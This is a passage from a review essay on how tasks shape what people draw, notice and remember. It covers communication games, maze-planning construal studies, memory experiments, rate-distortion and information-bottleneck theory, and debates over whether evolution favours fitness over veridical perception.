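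Over the eight repetitions, accuracy rose from 76% to 90%, the average time to answer fell from 12.2 to 6.8 seconds, and sketchers used fewer and fewer strokes. Part of this improvement came from practice at the game. Accuracy also rose by 7.1 points on chairs that people drew only twice, compared with 14.5 points on the repeated chairs. About half of the accuracy gain therefore seems to come from having drawn the same chair for the same partner before.

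Over repetitions, each pair's drawings of a chair became more alike, while different pairs' drawings of the same chair became slightly less alike. Pairs were settling on conventions, meaning agreed shorthand that works because both players remember the earlier, fuller drawings.

To find out how much that memory mattered, Hawkins and colleagues showed the finished drawings to 223 outsiders, who also chose among four chairs and learned after each choice whether they were right. One group saw all the drawings from a single pair, in order. The other saw a mix of drawings from ten pairs, each at about the same point in the sequence as in its original game. Accuracy rose by 15.8 points in the first group and by 5.6 in the second.

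Both groups had the same amount of practice, so the difference comes from following one sketcher's drawings as they developed. The outsiders who did so improved as much as the original partners (15.9 points) but were less accurate overall (75% against 88%). They had no influence on the drawings, so watching the shorthand develop was enough to learn it.

The 5.6-point rise in the outsiders' accuracy is harder to interpret because it combines two opposite effects. Practice should have made them better at guessing, while sparser drawings from unfamiliar sketchers should have made the task harder. Since accuracy rose, the late drawings must still have been readable to people who had missed the earlier ones.

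### The parts that survive

A pair could agree on any marks, such as a dot for one chair and a cross for another. Some earlier work had suggested that drawings drift towards arbitrary symbols like these. Hawkins and colleagues tested this with about 65 new pairs, changing one rule so that the viewer had to wait until the sketcher had finished before answering. Under the old rule, drawings could have become shorter just because viewers answered sooner.

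They then asked 117 people to paint over the parts of each chair that set it apart from another chair in its group of four. Other people painted the part of the chair that each stroke represented. The researchers combined these two sets of markings to calculate the average diagnosticity of the parts in each drawing. From the start of the game to the end, this average rose for the chairs that people drew repeatedly, relative to the chairs they drew only twice. One target, for instance, was a folding chair with a distinctive backrest and legs but an ordinary seat, which a shorter drawing can leave out.

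The measure shows which parts people kept, but not how well they drew them. A careless curve for a backrest counts the same as an accurate one if the annotator recognises what it stands for. Annotators could also see the pair's earlier drawings, which helped them interpret marks that would have puzzled a stranger. Even so, the choice of parts was clearly not arbitrary, and outsiders could still interpret the drawings.

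In these games, a drawing is often useful because it closely resembles selected parts of the object. A drawing of just the backrest is a poor likeness of the whole chair, but it helps the partner because it looks like that particular backrest. Usefulness and likeness therefore conflict only in part. Drawing the rest of the chair takes strokes that could go to the backrest, but the backrest itself has to be a good likeness for the drawing to work.

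This kind of usefulness also differs from the one in the machine study. A drawn backrest helps the viewer click on the right chair but doesn't show how the chair folds. This is closer to the usefulness Peng, Tucker and colleagues have in mind when they equate functional properties with downstream task use. The games are better evidence for the default claim, (b), than the machine study in one respect, because people adjusted the detail by themselves when only the alternatives changed. But people always had a partner and a goal, so the games can't show what they keep when they have neither.

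Hawkins and colleagues tested repeated drawing only with chairs, seen from one angle, and both players could see the alternatives. They expect the pattern to hold for other objects, given the results with birds, cars and dogs in the single-round game. They are less sure about messages that don't describe how something looks, such as a number, a story or a causal mechanism. An arrow in a diagram, for instance, can represent a force without resembling it.

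### Readable to whom?

Drawings can move much further from likeness when people draw words instead of chairs. In *Style of pictorial representation is shaped by intergroup contact*, Granito, Tehrani and colleagues (2019) had 54 students draw words such as "actor", "sweat", "fame" and "glory" for each other over many rounds. Some played only within a fixed group of three, while others alternated between their own group and partners from other groups. At the end, everyone drew each word once more, and 180 outsiders tried to match these drawings to the list of words.

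Players in the isolated groups reduced their drawings of people and objects to a few lines that no longer resembled anything. These abstractions worked well for their partners, but almost no one else could understand them. The researchers estimated that outsiders were 38% more likely to understand a drawing from a group that had met others. Drawings from those groups were also more likely to contain recognisable figures.

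Having more partners alone didn't prevent this. In a third arrangement, nine students all played with one another, and their drawings became about as hard for outsiders to read as those of the isolated threes. Having to communicate with people who had not learned the same shorthand seems to be what kept drawings readable.

The evidence is thin, with only two sets of nine students in each arrangement. The words probably also made drift more likely than the chairs did, since an idea like "glory" has no visible parts to preserve. The way the drawings changed is still informative. When players first met people from other groups, their shorthand failed and they went back to recognisable pictures. At first they returned to the shorthand with their own group, but later they used the recognisable pictures there too, presumably because one version of each drawing is easier to remember than two.

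## What people notice and remember when they have a task

People draw to communicate, so they can leave out details they saw. Someone who draws only the backrest of a chair may still remember the seat. Drawings therefore can't settle claim (c), that the mind discards useless detail before any drawing starts. A better test is a task with no audience, where people look at something, use it for their own purposes, and then answer questions about what they noticed.

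In *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021) used mazes to study what people notice and remember when they have a task. Each maze was an 11-by-11 grid with a cross-shaped wall in the middle, seven blue obstacles, a goal, and a dot that people moved with the arrow keys. In the first experiment, the whole maze stayed in view, so people could have taken every obstacle into account. Ho and colleagues predicted that people would instead plan with a construal, a simplified version of the maze containing only the obstacles worth thinking about.

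### What an obstacle is worth

Their rule for the best construal, which they call value-guided construal, is a subtraction:

VOR(*c*) = U(π*c*) − |*c*|

Here VOR stands for "value of representation", *c* is the set of obstacles in the construal, and |*c*| is how many there are. π*c* is the best plan for an imaginary maze that contains only those obstacles. U is how well this plan does in the real maze, where every step loses one point. Each obstacle a person includes lowers VOR by one point, but leaving one out can lower it far more if the plan runs into that obstacle.

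A small invented maze shows how this works. The dot starts at S and has to reach G, and the letters A, B and C mark obstacles:

```
.  .  B  .  .
S  .  A  .  G
.  .  .  .  .
.  .  C  .  .
```

A planner who ignores all three obstacles heads straight for G and gets stuck against A. In the model, getting stuck costs 100 points, because the dot goes on losing a point per step forever and each later step counts 1% less. (For short routes this discount hardly matters, so the figures below ignore it.)

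A planner who includes only A knows to go around it, but the routes above and below both look six steps long. Half the time this planner goes up and gets stuck against B, so the average penalty is 53 points. Including B as well makes the lower route the clear choice. Adding C doesn't change the plan, and it increases the penalty by another point.

| Obstacles in the construal | Result in the real maze | Cost of including them | Value |
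|---|---|---|---|
| None | −100 | 0 | −100 |
| A | −53 | 1 | −54 |
| A and B | −6 | 2 | −8 |
| A, B and C | −6 | 3 | −9 |

Like the model of the sketcher, this model uses a softmax rule to make better construals more likely, here with VOR divided by 0.1. A one-point lead in VOR therefore makes "A and B" about 22,000 times as likely as "A, B and C", so the model predicts that people will be aware of A and B but not C. This differs from what simple nearness would suggest, because the route runs right past C and never touches B.

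### What planners reported

After each maze, Ho and colleagues highlighted the obstacles one at a time and asked, "How aware of the highlighted obstacle were you at any point?" In a later experiment, some people instead saw two obstacles in different places and had to say which one had been in the maze. In two more experiments, the obstacles stayed invisible until the person moved the mouse over them, so the researchers could record what people chose to look at while planning.

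| Experiment | People | Measure | Effect of a prediction one standard deviation higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacles always visible | 161 | Awareness, from 0 to 1 | +0.133 |
| Obstacles vanish at the first step | 162 | Awareness, from 0 to 1 | +0.115 |
| Some relevant obstacles far from the best route | 78 | Awareness, from 0 to 1 | +0.175 |
| Same mazes, other people | 78 | Choosing the right position | Odds × 1.9 |
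| Obstacles invisible until the mouse reaches them | 167 and 179 | Uncovering the obstacle | Odds × 2.0 and × 2.2 |

The formula tends to produce predictions close to 0 or 1. If most are, the first result means people rated relevant obstacles about a quarter of the scale higher than irrelevant ones. That difference is substantial, but far from the all-or-nothing choice in the worked example.

People might remember an obstacle just because they looked at it or moved past it. To check this, Ho and colleagues gave the same memory questions to people who hadn't planned anything. Some had watched the maze as a pattern while waiting for a red dot to appear, and others had followed a trail of crumbs along an earlier player's route. After adjusting for these people's answers, the model still predicted what planners remembered. The effect on choosing the right position hardly shrank (from × 1.9 to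 × 1.8), but the effect on awareness ratings fell from 0.175 to 0.054. Much of the effect on ratings therefore seems to come from seeing the maze or moving through it, not from planning.

The researchers also compared their model with ten other predictors. In the first experiment, an obstacle's distance from the route a person took predicted awareness better than the construal model did. Removing distance from the full statistical analysis worsened the fit about twice as much as removing the construal model. The construal model predicted awareness better in mazes designed to separate the two, where some relevant obstacles were far from the route. Planning therefore influences what people remember, but in ordinary mazes distance from the route explains more.

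### Useful or just used?

Finding the best construal under this rule takes much more work than planning once with every obstacle included. Someone would have to compare plans for every possible set of obstacles, which means 128 sets when there are seven obstacles, and test each plan in the full maze. Ho and colleagues say they offer the rule as a standard for good simplification, not as a description of the steps people go through.

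In *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning*, Chen, Cheyette and colleagues (2026) propose planning steps that a person could follow. The planner starts with almost nothing in mind and imagines moving towards the goal. When the imagined path hits an obstacle, the planner adds that obstacle and finds a new path. The planner may forget obstacles that haven't mattered for a while.

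In the small maze, this planner runs into A and then tries either the upper or the lower route. It never encounters B on the lower route, so if people planned this way, they would represent B only about half the time. Value-guided construal predicts that they would represent it almost always.

Chen and colleagues reanalysed the maze data and found that their model fitted better. The two models predicted recall almost equally well, with correlations of 0.95 and 0.93 between prediction and behaviour. The gap was larger when predicting which hidden obstacles people uncovered, at 0.88 against 0.65 in one experiment and 0.95 against 0.74 in the other.

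They also designed a test where the two accounts make different predictions. People saw a ball above a set of obstacles and predicted which of five bins it would fall into. Some obstacles were certain to deflect the ball but made no difference to the bin. Others could change the bin, but an imagined ball, whose path is a little uncertain, would hit them only about half the time. People remembered the first kind well and the second only moderately, whereas value-guided construal predicts that they will forget the first and remember the second. The correlation with people's memory was 0.84 for the just-in-time model and −0.65 for value-guided construal.

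The negative figure overstates how badly value-guided construal does in general, because the researchers chose scenes that would separate the models. In an earlier experiment with 220 people and more ordinary scenes, its correlation with recall was 0.82, compared with 0.87 for just-in-time. The result still affects what "useful" can mean in claim (c). An obstacle that deflects the ball without changing which bin it lands in is useless in hindsight, but people can't know that until they imagine the fall. They seem to remember what they used while working on the problem, whether or not it affected the answer.

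### How attention spills over

Neither model takes account of how attention spreads over a picture. In *How attention simplifies mental representations for planning*, da Silva Castanheira, He and colleagues (2026) reanalysed two of the maze datasets and ran a new laboratory experiment with 35 people. Participants saw each maze for six seconds and planned while keeping their eyes on its centre, which an eye tracker checked. The obstacles then disappeared, and participants moved the dot from memory.

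In all three datasets, people who were aware of one obstacle tended to be aware of its nearest neighbours too, and less aware of the obstacles furthest away. This held for both relevant and irrelevant obstacles, even after the researchers adjusted for the construal model's predictions. They interpret it as a spotlight of attention that also covers whatever is next to the thing a person needs.

To add the spotlight to the model, they averaged each obstacle's predicted relevance with the mean for its neighbours within three squares. Suppose an obstacle has a prediction of 0.9 and two neighbours at 0.1 and 0.2. The neighbours' mean is 0.15, so the new prediction is (0.9 + 0.15) / 2, or about 0.53. Obstacles with no neighbours in that range keep their original prediction. This version predicted awareness better than the original in every dataset.

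Some of the apparent spillover may arise because two neighbouring obstacles are often both close to the route. Ho and colleagues had found that distance from the route was the best single predictor of awareness in their first experiment. The controls that da Silva Castanheira and colleagues describe include distance from the start, the goal, the walls and the centre, but not from the route.

The other main finding is that people's awareness matched the original construal model more closely when the relevant obstacles were mostly on the left or right. The effect was small but reliable in all three datasets, and there was no consistent effect for top and bottom. In the new experiment, the spotlight version did better for mazes with relevant obstacles on both sides, and the original model did better when they were on one side. For three mazes, people on average attended to the wrong side.

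Some people concentrated on one half of the maze even when both halves mattered, and those who did so in one type of maze tended to do so in the other (rank correlation 0.88). People with the strongest spillover distinguished most sharply between obstacles they had noticed and obstacles they hadn't. This second relationship may be partly arithmetic, since someone who rates every obstacle about the same can show little effect of neighbours.

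These departures from the ideal construal seem to have hurt people's performance very little. People solved 95% of the mazes within 20 seconds and by a route close to the shortest, and they were faster on trials where their awareness fitted the model worse. da Silva Castanheira and colleagues suspect that layout affects both speed and awareness in ways the model doesn't capture. The mazes were easy enough that a poor construal was usually sufficient, so they can't show that people simplify well because they have to.

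### The name or the colour

A construal includes or leaves out a whole maze obstacle, but a task involving a real object may need just one of its many features. Robinson and Triesch (2008) tested this in *Task-specific modulation of memory for object features in natural scenes*. They showed 44 students photographs of indoor and outdoor scenes and marked eight objects in each, one after another. Half the students named each object and the other half said what colour it was. All of them believed the study was about naming things.

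Between one and four minutes later, the students took a surprise test in which they saw an altered version of each scene and had to identify which of the eight marked places had changed. Students who had named objects were better at noticing a new object, and students who had reported colours were better at noticing a change of colour. So people remembered more about the feature they had used, even though both groups had looked at the same places for about the same time.

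However, students still noticed some changes that had nothing to do with their task. Across both groups, they found 59% of such changes to objects and 30% of those to colours, whereas guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

The type of description made no reliable difference when a different group took the test within seconds of describing each scene. Those students knew about the test and had practised for it, but the shorter delay is the likelier explanation, because the effect of the task mostly persisted in two further experiments with a longer delay, even when students expected a test. If so, the selection happens at least partly in what people retain, or can still retrieve, after a minute. Robinson and Triesch add that the task may affect how students search the altered scene rather than what they store. A student who has just named 80 objects might look for unfamiliar objects and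 pay less attention to colours. They suggest having everyone do both tasks and mixing the scenes at the test, which would separate the two explanations.

### Remembering more than anyone asked for

Other experiments have found that people retain a remarkable amount of detail. In *Visual long-term memory has a massive storage capacity for object details*, Brady, Konkle and colleagues (2008) showed 14 adults pictures of 2,500 objects, for three seconds each, over five and a half hours. Afterwards, people saw pairs of pictures and chose the one they had seen before:

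- 92.5% were right when the other picture showed a completely different kind of object.
- 87.6% were right when it showed another object of the same kind.
- 87.2% were right when it showed the same object in a different state or pose.

These are average shares of correct answers, and guessing would give 50%. Assuming people either knew the answer or guessed, they knew it for about three quarters of the pairs in the two harder conditions. They couldn't have picked out the useful detail in advance, because nobody told them which objects would be tested or what the alternative would be. Brady and colleagues point out that one benefit of storing so much is that people don't have to decide now what will matter later.

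This is a problem for a strong version of (c), but a smaller one than it first appears, because the researchers had told people to remember all the details, which made detail part of the task. They also caution that their results don't imply photographic memory, and that people may often fail to store such details in everyday life. The review *Keeping it real* notes that other kinds of memory test have given lower estimates of how many pictures people remember, although the memories they did keep were no less detailed.

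Stronger evidence against (c) comes from pictures that people were supposed to ignore. In *High-Fidelity Visual Long-Term Memory within an Unattended Blink of an Eye*, Kuhbandner, Rosas-Corona and Spachtholz (2017) showed people a rapid stream of object pictures with words printed over them, each for half a second. People had to watch for repeated words and didn't know that a memory test would follow. They still recognised the pictures well above chance, even when they had to remember detailed features to do so. People evidently remember some useless detail without trying to.

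Choosing between two pictures is easier than drawing one from memory, so a person might pass these tests with patchy memories. Bainbridge, Hall and Baker (2019) set a harder test in *Drawings of real-world scenes during free recall*. Thirty people studied 30 photographs of scenes for ten seconds each, spent 11 minutes repeating strings of digits, and then drew every scene they could remember. They knew there would be a memory test but not what kind. Separate groups drew with the photograph in view, one second after seeing it, or from only a category name such as "kitchen".

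| Drawing made | Raters who matched it to the right photograph (of 3) | Share of the scene's objects in the drawing |
|---|---|---|
| With the photograph in view | 92.5% | 51.5% |
| One second after seeing it | 96.0% | 42.1% |
| After 11 minutes | 84.3% | 37.4% |
| From the category name only | 30.7% | 26.5% |

All three photographs in the matching test showed the same type of scene, so a drawing of a generic kitchen wouldn't have been enough to identify the right one. The delayed drawings also contained few invented objects, about one for every five drawings, and objects were off from their true positions by an average of less than a tenth of the picture's width or height.

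People drawing from memory included 37.4% of the objects, almost three quarters as many as people copying the photograph. Even with the photograph in front of them, the copiers left out nearly half the objects, presumably because drawing is slow and some objects are small. Counting what is missing from a drawing therefore greatly overstates what is missing from memory. However, people remembered only 12 of the 30 scenes well enough to draw them unprompted, plus about six more when the researchers named an object from the scene.

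These people only had to remember the scenes, so this is one of the closest things to a neutral condition for the default claim, (b). If people favour what is useful or meaningful by default, they should have remembered the meaningful objects best. Bainbridge and colleagues compared recall with two computed maps of each photograph, which showed how visually conspicuous each region was and how meaningful other people found it. Both maps predicted which objects people drew after the delay, but only weakly (rank correlations of 0.25 and 0.19), and meaning added nothing once the analysis included conspicuousness. "Meaningful" isn't the same as "useful", but we wouldn't expect this result if people mainly remembered the functional parts of a scene.

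### Does "I wasn't aware of it" mean it wasn't there?

The maze results and the memory results conflict only if a low awareness rating means that an obstacle left no trace. But people rate their awareness after the trial, and they may well judge it by how much thought they gave the obstacle. In that case the ratings measure what people used. Someone could see at a glance that an obstacle was in the corner and ignore it for that reason.

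da Silva Castanheira and colleagues found that the ratings agreed well with other measures. The correlation was 0.86 with how accurately a different group recalled the same obstacles, and 0.76 with how often people uncovered them. This shows that the ratings aren't arbitrary, but only that the measures put the obstacles in a similar order. An obstacle can come last on every measure and still have left a memory, as the irrelevant colours did for the students who named objects.

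People feel that they see a rich and detailed world, yet do badly when experimenters ask about the details. Many observers, for example, fail to notice large changes between two flickering versions of a photograph. Some theorists conclude that the richness is an illusion, and others that people experience more than they can report. In *Demystifying visual awareness*, Rosenholtz (2020) argues that the tests are often the problem, because they require difficult decisions or depend on information that peripheral vision doesn't preserve. In one experiment, she and her co-workers told people exactly what would change and where. Even then, people had to look more directly at the changes that others had been slow to find than at the ones others had found quickly.

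The spillover between obstacles may also reflect crowding, the difficulty people have telling apart objects that are close together when they aren't looking directly at them. The new maze experiment required people to keep their eyes on the centre, which ruled out eye movements as an explanation but left most of the maze in their peripheral vision. da Silva Castanheira and colleagues note the resemblance to crowding. People may have reported some irrelevant obstacles because they couldn't easily separate them from the relevant ones, and not because they had attended to the wrong ones.

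So (c) is too strong if taken literally. A task influences what people think about while they plan and what they can retrieve a few minutes later, but they often remember a good deal that the task never required. The clearest cases of people never taking in a detail come from the mazes with invisible obstacles, because people can't represent an obstacle they never uncovered. But in those mazes, people had to move the mouse each time they wanted to look at something. In an ordinary maze, they can see many obstacles at a glance, so they have much less reason to be selective about what they see.

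## Theory: when discarding detail pays and when fidelity does

When every extra detail takes resources to store, it matters which details are worth keeping. Rate-distortion theory, which the mathematician Claude Shannon developed in the 1940s and 1950s, gives the smallest number of bits a code needs to hold its average error within a chosen limit.

The theory measures how much a code reveals about its input by their mutual information. If X is the input and Z is the code:

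I(X;Z) = H(X) − H(X|Z)

H(X) is the uncertainty about the input before seeing the code, and H(X|Z) is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards, both in bits. Suppose a box holds one of eight equally likely objects. The uncertainty is three bits, because three well-chosen yes/no questions are enough to identify the object. A code that narrows the eight possibilities to four leaves two bits of uncertainty, so it carries one bit of information about the object. The "complexity" of a learned code is likewise the amount of information it carries about its input.

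The rate-distortion function is then:

R(D) = the minimum of I(X;X̂) over all codes whose average d(X,X̂) is at most D

X̂ is what the receiver reconstructs or concludes from the code, d is the cost of each possible mistake, and D is the average cost the user will tolerate. (Strictly, R(D) is the limit for encoding long runs of inputs together. A code that handles one object at a time may need more bits.)

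Whoever uses the theory chooses d, which could be squared pixel error or lost payoff, for example. Hoffman and Singh (2012), in *Computational Evolutionary Perception*, give the example of a path along a cliff, where misjudging distance can be fatal on one side and harmless on the other. Both mistakes count the same if d measures error in metres, but if it measures harm, nearly all the harm is on the cliff side, so a good code uses most of its bits there.

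### One bit for a berry

Suppose some invented berries have three features. The skin is light or dark, the sides are plain or striped, and a small spot near the stem is present or absent. Only the spot shows whether a berry is edible. Each feature is equally likely to take either value, independently of the other two, so there are eight equally common kinds of berry. In a picture, the skin moves the pixel values 3 units above or below their average, the stripes move them 2 units, and the spot moves them 1. Squaring these shifts gives variances of 9, 4 and 1, which add up to 14.

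If there is room for only one bit, storing the skin leaves a pixel error of 4 + 1 = 5 out of 14, and no other one-bit code has a lower error. But the spot can't be predicted from the skin, so anyone who uses this code to decide what to eat will be right 50% of the time. Storing the spot leaves a pixel error of 9 + 4 = 13, almost as bad as storing nothing, but anyone who uses that code will be right about edibility 100% of the time.

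Both codes carry exactly one bit about the berry, and which one is better depends entirely on d. The number of bits needed for a perfect score also depends on d. It is three if d counts pixel errors and one if d counts wrong answers about edibility.

### The information bottleneck

In 1999, Naftali Tishby, Fernando Pereira and William Bialek proposed a way to build the purpose into the calculation. Their method, the information bottleneck, looks for the code that minimises:

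I(X;Z) − βI(Z;Y)

Y is whatever matters, such as whether the berry is edible. The first term penalizes all the information the code carries about the input, and the second rewards the information it carries about Y. The number β sets how many extra bits about the input are worth keeping to gain one bit about Y. Researchers also train neural networks on approximations of this objective.

With β = 3, the berries give these scores, where lower is better:

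| What the code stores | I(X;Z) | I(Z;Y) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Skin | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Spot | 1 | 1 | −2 |
| All three features | 3 | 1 | 0 |

Encoding the spot is best, and encoding the skin is worse than encoding nothing because it adds a penalty and has no use. If β is below 1, the penalty for encoding the spot also outweighs its usefulness, so the best code is empty.

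Now suppose Y is X itself, so everything about the berry matters. The two terms become the same quantity, and the score is (1 − β) × I(X;Z). For any β above 1, the best code keeps all three features. The information bottleneck discards whatever doesn't bear on Y, so when Y is the whole input, the aim becomes fidelity rather than discarding detail.

Fidelity here is measured in bits, not pixel error. Each of the three features carries one bit, so a bottleneck with room for only one would do equally well by keeping the skin or the spot. Keeping the skin would reduce pixel error more, because the skin changes the picture more.

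### Three questions instead of one

People want to know more than one thing about real berries. Suppose the skin shows whether a berry is ripe, the stripes show whether it will keep, and the spot still shows whether it is edible. Someone will ask one of these three questions, each equally likely, but we have to choose the code before we know which.

Storing a single feature answers the question about that feature perfectly and leaves a 50% chance of being right on each of the other two, for an average accuracy of 66.7%. A better bit to store is the majority value, which records whether the berry has at least two of the three marks (dark skin, stripes, a spot). Each feature agrees with the majority in six of the eight kinds of berry, so answering every question with the majority value is right 75% of the time.

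| What the code stores | Bits | Pixel error (of 14) | Right about edibility | Right on average, three questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 14 | 50% | 50% |
| Skin | 1 | 5 | 50% | 66.7% |
| Spot | 1 | 13 | 100% | 66.7% |
| Majority value | 1 | 10.5 | 75% | 75% |
| Skin and stripes | 2 | 1 | 50% | 83.3% |
| Stripes and spot | 2 | 9 | 100% | 83.3% |
| All three features | 3 | 0 | 100% | 100% |

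No one-bit code can get more than 75% of the answers right, and no two-bit code can get more than 83.3%. One bit has two values, so it allows only two sets of answers, and each set is entirely right for just one kind of berry. The other six kinds each get at least one wrong answer, so at least 6 of the 24 answers are wrong. Two bits allow four sets, which leaves four kinds with at least one wrong answer each, so at least 4 of the 24 are wrong.

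With one question, a second and third bit were useless. With three questions, they are useful, and the only code that lets every question be answered correctly is also the only one with no pixel error. Fidelity becomes useful again when there are many tasks, but the details with the most pixel variance don't necessarily become useful first. The two-bit codes in the table are equally useful on average, yet one has nine times the pixel error of the other.

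The most useful single bit may also match no feature that people have a word for. The majority value, "at least two of dark, striped and spotted", is an example. This could make learned codes harder for people to read, but it depends on how we measure usefulness. The majority value carries only about 0.19 bits about each answer, while a single feature carries a full bit about one answer and nothing about the others, or 0.33 on average. If we measure usefulness in bits, as the information bottleneck does, a feature with an ordinary name would be the better choice.

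### Does evolution favour fitness over truth?

The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman and his colleagues argue that natural selection shaped perception to track what helps an organism survive and reproduce, rather than the world as it is. Their interface theory of perception compares perception to a computer desktop, where an icon helps the user delete or copy a file without resembling anything inside the machine.

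*Natural selection and veridical perceptions* (Mark, Marion and Hoffman, 2010) tested the idea with simulated foragers. ("Veridical" means true to the world.) Two agents at a time each chose one of three territories. "Truth" agents saw the exact amount of every resource, from 1 to 100 units. "Simple" agents saw green if the amount of one resource was above a threshold and red if it wasn't. The payoffs determined how common each type became in the next generation.

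In the first games, more of a resource was always better, but agents lost some of their payoff for the information they used. With one resource, seeing the exact amounts in three territories takes about 20 bits, while seeing each territory as one of two colours takes three bits. The simple agents, which saw only the colours, also chose first, on the assumption that seeing less takes less time. They drove the truth agents to extinction for most thresholds between the two colours, and the truth agents won only when the deduction for information was very small.

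Those results show that perceiving more detail can leave an agent worse off. But green still means more than red, so they don't show that perception should distort anything. To test that, Mark and colleagues needed a resource an animal can have too much of, like salt. They made the payoff highest at 50 units and lower on both sides, then added two types of agent with three colours each. One used its colours in order, for low, middle and high amounts. The other, the interface agent, grouped amounts by payoff, so far too little and far too much looked the same.

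| What the agent sees | Average payoff, free information | Average payoff, costly information |
|---|---|---|
| Exact amounts | 64.5 | 58.0 |
| Three colours, grouped by payoff | 61.8 | 61.4 |
| Three colours, in order of amount | 59.1 | 58.7 |

(These are payoffs against an interface opponent. "Costly" means that the truth agent paid 10% of its expected payoff for information, and the others paid at the same rates for fewer bits.)

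Truth agents did best when gathering information didn't reduce their payoff. Interface agents took over once it used up more than about 4.3% of the truth agents' payoff. That threshold fell to 2.8% with 30 territories to choose from, and to 0.5% with 30 resources in each territory. So the truth agents lost because gathering exact information reduced their payoff, not because the information misled them.

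Comparing the two three-colour agents is the fairer test of the interface theory because their costs were the same. The agent that grouped amounts by payoff earned nearly 5% more than the one that kept them in order. This matches the berry example, with amounts in place of features. An ordered code works well when errors are measured in units of the resource, but in this game they were measured in payoff.

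Mark and colleagues claimed only that selection *can* drive truth to extinction. Later statements are stronger. Hoffman (2016), in *The Interface Theory of Perception*, writes that veridical perceptions are "never more fit" than equally complex ones tuned to fitness. *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception* (2020) offers a theorem that a strategy which maximises expected payoff does consistently better than one which estimates the true state of the world. The direction of this result is hardly surprising, because when two strategies have the same information and the score is average payoff, nothing can beat maximising average payoff. The theorem does not settle whether an animal has only one payoff to maximise.

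### One way of seeing, many goals

Berke, Walter-Terrill, Jara-Ettinger and Scholl took up that question in *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations* (2022). They imagine a frog whose eggs survive only in brackish pools. If the frog only had to lay eggs, it could see fresh and very salty water as the same, since both are bad for eggs. But suppose the frog also eats fly larvae, and the best larvae live in fresh water. If it can't tell fresh water from very salty water, it can still find good pools for its eggs, but it will hunt badly.

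Berke and colleagues based their simulations on earlier models from Hoffman's group. A resource came in 11 amounts, and each agent had a fixed code that showed every amount as either red or green. The codes could colour the amounts in any pattern. They called a code veridical if it preserved order, with all the reds on one side of a single boundary and all the greens on the other. Only about 1% of the 2,048 possible codes do this, so a random starting population contained very few of them.

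Each goal was a payoff curve over the 11 amounts. The researchers excluded curves that only rise or only fall, because an ordered code suits those automatically. In each generation, 1,000 agents made 100 choices, each with a goal drawn at random from the set. The agent knew which goal applied, worked out which colour had the higher expected payoff, and picked something of that colour. Agents with higher total payoffs had more offspring. Offspring inherited their parent's code, but each of its 11 colours had a 0.1% chance of flipping.

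After 1,500 generations, Berke and colleagues checked which code was most common, and repeated this 1,000 times for each number of goals:

| Goals in the set | Simulations in which the most common code was ordered |
|---|---|
| 1 | 8% |
| 5 | 12% |
| 200 | More than half |
| 2,000 | 97% |

The 8% with one goal were mostly accidents in which the best amounts lay towards one end. With 2,000 goals, 82% of all agents had a code that split the amounts into five on one side and six on the other.

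This can happen even when an animal has two goals rather than thousands, provided they differ enough. In a second set of simulations with two goals, an ordered code won 10% of the time when the payoff curves were nearly identical, 91% when they overlapped by half, and every time when they overlapped by only about a tenth.

Order returns because similar amounts usually have similar payoffs, whatever the goal. Giving neighbouring amounts the same colour therefore loses little payoff for most goals, while giving the same colour to amounts that are far apart loses a lot for many of them. Berke and colleagues acknowledge that this depends on fairly smooth payoff curves. They would expect no code to have an advantage if payoffs varied randomly from one amount to the next.

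"Veridical" is also a modest standard here. A code that labels amounts 1 to 5 red and 6 to 11 green preserves their order, but it carries only about one of the 3.5 bits needed to identify the amount. Every agent had just two colours, so the simulations couldn't show agents regaining detail. They show that agents come to use their one bit to track the amount itself when no single payoff is worth tracking on its own.

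### Could perception change with the goal?

The result also requires the code to stay fixed while goals change. If the frog could switch to one way of seeing for laying eggs and another for hunting, each could be as distorted as Hoffman's theory predicts. Berke and colleagues argue that human vision doesn't switch like this. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, for example, two equal lines still appear to differ in length after the viewer has measured them. But the researchers present their argument as conditional, because psychologists disagree about how far goals and beliefs can alter what people see.

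The psychologist Gary Lupyan raised the objection about multiple tasks before these simulations, in the Psychonomic Society's *#interfacetheory*, a commentary on Hoffman's work. He imagined a world of block towers in which all that matters is whether a tower will fall. According to the interface theory, all stable towers should look identical in that world. We notice whether a tower is stable, but we can also count its blocks and predict which way it will fall.

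In *Exploring the interface theory of perception*, Hoffman's co-workers Singh and Prakash replied that evolution could give an animal a separate representation for each payoff, which would take enormous resources, or a single one for all of them, which would suit none of them perfectly. They think a compromise is likely, with several representations but fewer than there are payoffs. They agree that having many tasks is what "leads to sensitivity to many perceptual dimensions".

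That concedes much of what Lupyan wanted, though Singh and Prakash don't accept that the added sensitivity makes perception true. In their view, even space and physical objects belong to the interface. Simulations of red and green codes can't settle whether this view is right, because the researchers decide in advance what the simulated world contains. The two sides are fairly close on the narrower question of which details are worth keeping. Berke and colleagues even suggest that the interface theory may apply to an animal with very few goals, such as a dung beetle.

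### Which distinctions are worth keeping

Dalla Riva (2026), in *Between Interface and Truth*, models both cases mathematically. An agent with a fixed code has to estimate the payoff of the state it sees, for a task drawn from a mix of tasks. Its best estimate is the average payoff of all the states that look the same to it, so its expected squared error is the variance of the payoff among those states. The error is zero only if states that look the same always have the same payoff.

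The cost of confusing two states therefore depends on how differently the tasks treat them:

σ²(w₁, w₂) = the average over tasks *f* of (*f*(w₁) − *f*(w₂))²

Here w₁ and w₂ are the two states, and *f*(w) is the payoff of state w for task *f*. The average gives more weight to more frequent or more important tasks.

Berke's frog makes a good example if we invent some numbers. A brackish pool is worth 1 for laying eggs, a fresh pool is worth 1 for hunting, and all other values are 0. The frog hunts twice as often as it lays eggs.

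| Pools that look the same | σ², eggs only | σ², eggs and hunting |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh and salty | 0 | 0.67 |
| Fresh and brackish | 1 | 1 |
| Brackish and salty | 1 | 0.33 |

If only eggs matter, the frog can confuse fresh and salty water without losing anything, as in Hoffman's theory. Once it also hunts, it loses something by confusing any two kinds of pool, so it needs three distinct percepts. If the three kinds are equally common and it can have only two percepts, it should merge brackish with salty, which also preserves the order of salinity.

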